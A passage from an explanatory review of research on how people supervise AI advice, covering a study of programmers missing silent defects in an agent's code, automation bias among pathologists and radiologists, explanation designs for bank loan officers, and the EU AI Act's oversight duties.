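The agent wrote a function for each task, and the programmer could read it, edit it, run it on any input or question the agent about it. Everyone had to run automatic checks before handing in the work, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two more, it had a visible defect that made it fail the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect but passed the checks.

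In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example didn't reveal this, but a programmer who entered a charge of $40 and a refund of $40 would see a balance of $40 instead of zero.

Programmers readily dealt with the visible defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

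| Silent defects for which the programmer ... | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|
| did something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| fixed it, by any method | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the example or asked the agent whether its code was right. These checks could feel like supervision but were unlikely to find the error. In five cases, programmers saw evidence of the defect (perception, in Endsley's terms) but didn't understand what it meant (comprehension).

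Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers were usually confident in their code even when it was wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed far more silent defects, but their confidence barely changed.

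The programmers' confidence was high partly because of the procedure, since they moved on only when the checks had passed and they were satisfied. Their high confidence is still a reason to be careful about using people's confidence to decide which work needs a second look.

How thorough people felt they had been, compared with their own other tasks, was a better sign of whether they had caught a defect. Sixteen programmers fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Programmers also spent 10.8 minutes on silent defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defects after finding them, and finding a defect may also make people feel thorough.

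Detection differed a good deal with skill:

| Self-rated skill in Python | Programmers | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The sample included few beginners and few advanced programmers, but the overall relationship was statistically significant (p = 0.041). This is almost the reverse of the 2019 result, in which people who claimed more familiarity knew less. The questions may explain some of the difference. These programmers rated themselves by what they could do, such as working comfortably with functions and data structures, whereas the players in 2019 said how familiar certain games were. Knowing how to program helped people supervise a programming agent, but experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with finding defects.

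Less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident. One said they understood the expected output but not all of the code, and they accepted the code after running the tests. An agent can let people produce work they can't check, and they have little reason to worry about it when the tests pass.

A run of successes during the session can't have made the programmers complacent. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks, and the programmers knew about at least two of those failures because the checks had failed. The researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI do suggest that success can lead to complacency. One user described checking a system's work at first, then handing the work over once the system was clearly doing a good job. The programmers in the experiment may have missed the defects because they brought their trust from more reliable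 agents elsewhere, because they trusted the checks, or because they didn't know what else to test.

Dissanayake and colleagues looked at whether recent success affected how often programmers fixed silent defects. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

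However, programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure had made them more careful only temporarily, their rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Only six people did the tasks in the order that produced the 9% figure, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, which may overstate the strength of the evidence.

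They also did not vary whether programmers received explanations. The results are relevant to what happens to people who supervise an AI system, but they do not show whether a written explanation of the code would have revealed the missing refunds or made the code look more convincing.

### Confidence in the system or in oneself

Of the two kinds of confidence, trust in the system is more strongly linked to lost awareness. People who trust a system have less reason to look at the raw information, and in studies of complacency, they look at it less when other tasks compete for their attention. But the evidence for this link is mostly indirect, because researchers tend to vary how reliable a system is or how much of the work it does, then infer that trust explains the change in monitoring. People can also lose awareness because their work is passive, even if they don't trust the system.

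Self-confidence could easily have the opposite effect. An officer who believes she judges applicants better than the system has to read their files, so she will probably know more about them than a colleague who accepts whatever the system recommends. The survey of office workers' critical thinking is at least consistent with this. She may understand the system poorly because she ignores its explanations, but she may still be the first person in the bank to hear about the factory.

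The programmers rated how sure they were that the finished code was right. That certainty could have come from the agent, the checks or their own skill, so the ratings don't show how confident they were in their own ability. The novices and experts in Minecraft differed in how fast they built, which measures skill, not confidence.

The 2019 players who claimed familiarity fit neither account well. They consulted the Guru less than others did, which makes complacency and distraction by the bar chart less likely explanations. But if they were self-confident, they should have watched the co-diners closely to make their own choices.

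Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by asking people beforehand how much they trust the system and how well they expect to do without it, then giving explanations to a random half. During the freezes, they would need to ask about the task as well as the AI, and they would also need to record where people had been looking. If self-confident people with explanations knew less about the task only when they had spent longer reading, distraction would be the likely cause. If they knew less even though they had barely glanced at the explanations, something else would have to be the cause, and shortening the explanations wouldn't help.

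## Explaining predictions to professionals

Many experiments on AI advice recruit online crowdworkers who have never done the task. Before a bank uses such results to design explanations for its loan officers, it needs to know whether professionals behave the same way in their own jobs.

### Automation bias among professionals

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examines why experiments on AI advice contradict each other. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on who took part and whether the task resembled their work.

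| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, on tasks in which they had no stake | 5 | 0 |
| Domain experts, on tasks unlike their work | 2 | 0 |
| Domain experts, on tasks like their work | 3 (much weaker evidence) | 4 |

The middle column adds up to ten, not nine, so at least one of the survey's counts is wrong. The pattern still suggests that crowd workers show more automation bias than professionals do at work. In the second row, experts also showed the bias when the task wasn't their own, so motivation may matter more than knowledge. Ziadeh and Knoche similarly argue that people who gain nothing from a careful answer do the minimum.

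But there are only two studies, and "much weaker evidence" could mean a smaller bias or just a smaller study. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts the system was meant for. The comparison is also about automation bias, so it doesn't show whether explanations have less effect on professionals.

Professionals can be misled. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Pathologists make this estimate before some genetic tests, which can miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells. Participants first judged the images unaided, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

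Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing needs. In 560 judgements with the AI, participants switched sides to agree with it 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560).

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone, so when the AI was wrong, it must have overturned correct judgements more than 7% of the time. But a pathologist who says 24% one week may say 27% two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task unaided, so some of the 38 errors may be ordinary variation. Overall, the AI reduced the average error in the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12.

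The countdown made these harmful switches worse, but not more common. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 19 points without the countdown and 28 with it.

The researchers measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1. Reliance averaged 0.51 and varied with experience and confidence.

| Difference between participants or judgements | Associated change in reliance |
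|---|---|
| One step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15, over 15) | −0.06 |
| One point more confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale | −0.03 |
| One point more confidence in the estimate made with the AI | +0.08 |

The first two rows fit the research on advice, in which knowledgeable and self-confident people gave advice less weight. The result for confidence in the unaided estimate is borderline (p = 0.050), and only two participants had less than five years' experience. Relying less on advice isn't necessarily better. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced staff may underuse accurate advice.

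The last row shows the opposite pattern. The AI's advice may have reassured people, who then relied on it more, or agreeing with the advice may have made them more confident. In either case, asking people about their confidence after they have seen the advice seems to measure something different from asking them before.

Every screen with AI advice also included explanations, in the form of typical examples and a display of the cells the AI had detected. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations had less effect on experienced staff.

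### When heatmaps helped and when they didn't

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which explanations clearly helped professionals. In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In early 2024, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI's score for each image, and a random group also saw a heatmap of the areas that most affected the score.

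| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on normal images and their accuracy on images with a defect or lesion, so nobody can score well by calling every image normal. The heatmaps didn't slow people down in either experiment.

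The heatmaps raised the balanced accuracy of the factory workers, who had an average of 13.8 years' experience, by 7.7 points. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with novices recruited online, the gain was 6.3 points. The difference is too small to show that the workers gained more, but there is no sign that they gained less. If explanations were redundant for people who know the work, the novices should have gained much more than the workers.

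The radiologists seem to have become more willing to accept the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. The reported rates imply that only five of the 50 predictions each radiologist saw were wrong, so the drop in the last row may be chance. Since the other 45 were right, accepting more predictions was bound to help. The workers, by contrast, overruled more of the wrong predictions. A likely reason is that they could compare the highlighted part of a circuit board with a picture of one without defects, whereas a faint patch on an X-ray is harder to check.

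In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment with much less reliable AI. According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They were right 73% of the time without AI. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that about half of the 457 clinicians saw a heatmap with each prediction. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models, for example by making one predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older.

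| AI model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the figure for biased predictions with heatmaps. The heatmaps drew attention to irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients, but this didn't restore the clinicians' accuracy. The clinicians were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Radiologists might have been better at recognising the bad cues.

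Heatmaps can also make little difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but this further gain was not significant.

The AI models in the factory and hospital experiments are now several years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the systems professionals use in late 2026. Heatmaps are less likely to have become easier to interpret, because they show which part of an image mattered but not why.

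### Why professionals set explanations aside

Professionals can easily skip an explanation, whereas people in an experiment have little to do except look at the screen. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviews research on why professionals skip explanations. Explanations often don't match the way experts reason, and they take time to read.

In one study, physicians used past cases to reach a diagnosis, but the AI's output gave them no access to such cases, and its explanations only added to their workload. In another, public administrators struggled with charts that required skills they didn't need for their jobs. Explanations can also be too simple, and healthcare staff ignored some that lacked medical detail. But when the same researchers tested detailed explanations, staff came to believe that the system reasoned as they did and relied on it too much.

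Simkute also interviewed life scientists who used AI software in their research. One thought an explanation could increase trust, but would still check unclear results by hand. Another didn't want to know how the software worked, because "I'm interested in biology". The scientists were more enthusiastic about practical feedback, such as a traffic-light display that showed when something had gone wrong and why.

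For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital for more than 500 hours, starting in 2019. Each department had an AI tool that gave results without reasons. The radiologists always made their own judgement first, and the tools' results differed from theirs in most of the cases the researchers saw.

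| Department | What the tool showed | What radiologists did when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around suspicious spots on a scan | Examined each spot again and often changed their judgement |
| Breast cancer | Shapes around suspicious areas on a mammogram | Glanced at the areas and mostly dismissed them |
| Bone age | An estimated age, already filled in on the report | Wondered about the difference but didn't investigate it |

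Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, so experience doesn't explain the difference. The lung radiologists could check the AI's marks themselves. They scrolled through the layers of the scan, changed the contrast and compared older images. They also believed the tool caught things they missed, so they thought the extra time was worthwhile.

The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. After years of seeing the tool mark harmless tissue, one said of its results, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." A heatmap would probably not have helped, since they already knew where the suspicious area was. They wanted to know why the tool had marked one patch of tissue and not an identical one beside it.

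In the bone-age department, radiologists compared an X-ray of a child's hand with standard images. Some gave the finger bones more weight than the wrist bones, and they wondered which bones the tool had used. One radiologist said they might disagree with the tool if it had relied on the wrist. A line stating which bones had mattered could have helped them decide whether to reconsider. None of the tools gave explanations, so the study can't show whether such an explanation would have worked.

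### Explanations on request or after a surprise

A bank could save time by showing explanations only when officers ask for them, but officers have to know that the explanations exist. Simkute's scientists had never heard of the slider in their software that showed how certain the AI was about its results. When Simkute asked the head of the development team how users learned about the slider, it turned out that the training booklet didn't mention it. Another developer tried to demonstrate the AI's confidence display and couldn't get it to work.

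The officers who most need an explanation may be the least likely to request one. In the 2019 game, players who said they were familiar with it knew less than the others but consulted the adviser less. Arnold and colleagues' accounting trainees learned more when explanations appeared automatically than when they had to ask for them.

Alternatively, the system could explain only the recommendations that surprise the officer. Suppose an officer working alone would decide 80 of 100 applications correctly, the system is right in 85, and their errors are independent. With only two options, the cases divide as follows.

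| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 68 | 12 |
| Officer wrong | 17 | 3 |

The officer and the AI disagree in 29 cases, so she would read 29 explanations instead of 100. She would get no explanation in the three cases where both are wrong. There would be more of these cases if the same unusual applicants misled them both. Research that Simkute reviews suggests experts are less likely to question a result that matches their own opinion, so an officer is unlikely to catch these errors without a prompt. The bank could reduce the problem by also explaining a random sample of the cases where they agree.

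Explaining only the recommendations that professionals disagree with saves less work the more often they disagree. In the departments that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, explaining every disagreement would have meant explaining most cases. The system also needs information about what a professional thinks before it can predict whether a recommendation will surprise her.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

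Officers who record a decision first have to look at the file before the recommendation can influence them. Ziadeh and Knoche cite evidence that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view, and that forming a view first can make their decisions more accurate.

A well-known 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, with 199 people recruited online, tested three ways to make people think before accepting advice: asking them to decide first, making them wait, and showing the advice only if they clicked for it. According to Simkute, such methods reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people found them less acceptable and more daunting. The manual adviser in the 2019 game was an earlier attempt to make people put effort into getting advice.

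Professionals might tolerate the extra step better than crowd workers because they are responsible for the result, or they might tolerate it less well because they would face it all day. Simkute warns that people may abandon a system that always slows them down, and suggests that a system with a long record of accuracy might not need to slow them down as much. But a long run of good results also tends to make people complacent.

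Deciding first doesn't guarantee that people will consider the advice afterwards. All three departments that Lebovitz and colleagues studied worked this way, but only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results. People who have already decided may look for reasons to dismiss advice they disagree with, especially when checking it is slow. A bank that required a first decision on every loan would also lose much of the time it hoped to save, since its officers would still have to judge every file. It could instead require one only for risky loans and a random sample of the others.

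*Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a more radical proposal to give AI and radiologists separate roles. The reason is that radiologists sometimes disregard AI suggestions and sometimes over-rely on them. Separate roles could remove much of the need to weigh the AI's judgement against the radiologist's, but the proposal still needs clinical testing.

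### Evidence for and against the user's own hypothesis

A system could help an officer test her own decision instead of recommending one. Suppose she is inclined to refuse an applicant because his income looks unstable. The system might show that his income fell in four of the last twelve months, which supports her view, and that he never missed a payment in those months, which counts against it. She would get information about the question she is considering and wouldn't have to work out how a general list of factors relates to it.

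This should suit professionals, because they usually have a hypothesis before they turn to the system. Ziadeh and Knoche found that most studies instead had people start with little idea of what the data would show. Those studies may therefore underestimate how useful explanations could be to an expert who wants to confirm or revise an opinion.

The two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment are a related design, but they concerned the AI's answer, not the participants' own.

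An officer could read only the evidence that supports her decision. Showing the opposing evidence first might help, though it would take up time on routine files where little evidence opposes her decision. A language model can write a plausible objection to almost any decision, so if one writes the evidence, each item should point to a fact in the file that she can check.

### Adapting explanations to skill or to confidence

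No single explanation will suit every officer. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who know a field well depend less on explanations of individual predictions and more on information about how the model works overall. Experts using a conversational system want brief answers, while novices also want it to explain the concepts. Simkute proposes a framework that matches explanations to the user's expertise, the level of risk and the time available. The framework draws on earlier research and workshops with interface designers, so it is not yet known whether professionals make better decisions with explanations designed this way.

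A system that adapts to expertise has to measure it, and the easiest way is to ask people how confident they are. Suppose a bank has 40 skilled officers and 60 less skilled ones. The skilled officers need only a short explanation of why the system made each recommendation, while the others also need to learn how the facts about an applicant relate to each other. The bank gives the short version to everyone who claims to be confident.

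| | Claims confidence, gets the short version | Admits doubt, gets the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 20 | 20 |
| Less skilled | 40 | 20 |

Only 40 of the 100 officers get the right version. The 20 skilled officers who say they are unsure lose some time, but the 40 less skilled officers who say they are confident don't get the help they need and are the least likely to notice. With a test that classified four out of five officers correctly, 80 would get the right version.

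These figures are invented, but reported familiarity was a poor guide to performance in the 2019 game, and confidence was also a poor guide in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment. Rosbach and colleagues' results suggest that if the bank asks officers how sure they are after they have seen the recommendation, those who rely on it most may give the highest ratings. The system would then treat these officers as experts and give them less explanation, even though they are the least likely to check its recommendations.

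Skill is harder to measure. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend that researchers record education, years of experience, job role and certificates instead of relying on self-ratings. These measures are more objective but still indirect, and an officer who is an expert on mortgages can be a novice on seasonal income. Having officers decide a sample of files unaided would be a better test, because the bank could compare their decisions by type of loan. Even then, the bank would get only slow and incomplete feedback on how loans turn out.

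It makes sense to use professionals' tested skill to choose what an explanation contains, and their confidence to choose when and how to show it. A less skilled officer who is sure of herself may dismiss the fullest explanation, and might learn more from seeing how her past overrides turned out. In the experiment on financial decisions, the response to selective advice depended on perceived expertise, not accuracy. A system that simply gave confident people less advice would leave many of their mistakes uncorrected.

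### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

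These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already under EU safety rules.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. An applicant who is refused a loan could ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An explanation written for the applicant may be of little use to the loan officer, who has to judge whether the system is right before making the decision.

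The Act doesn't prescribe a particular kind of explanation for the officer, so a bank could choose any of the designs above. An officer who knows about automation bias can still lack the time or knowledge to check a recommendation, so awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. A bank also can't establish that she is competent by asking how confident she feels.
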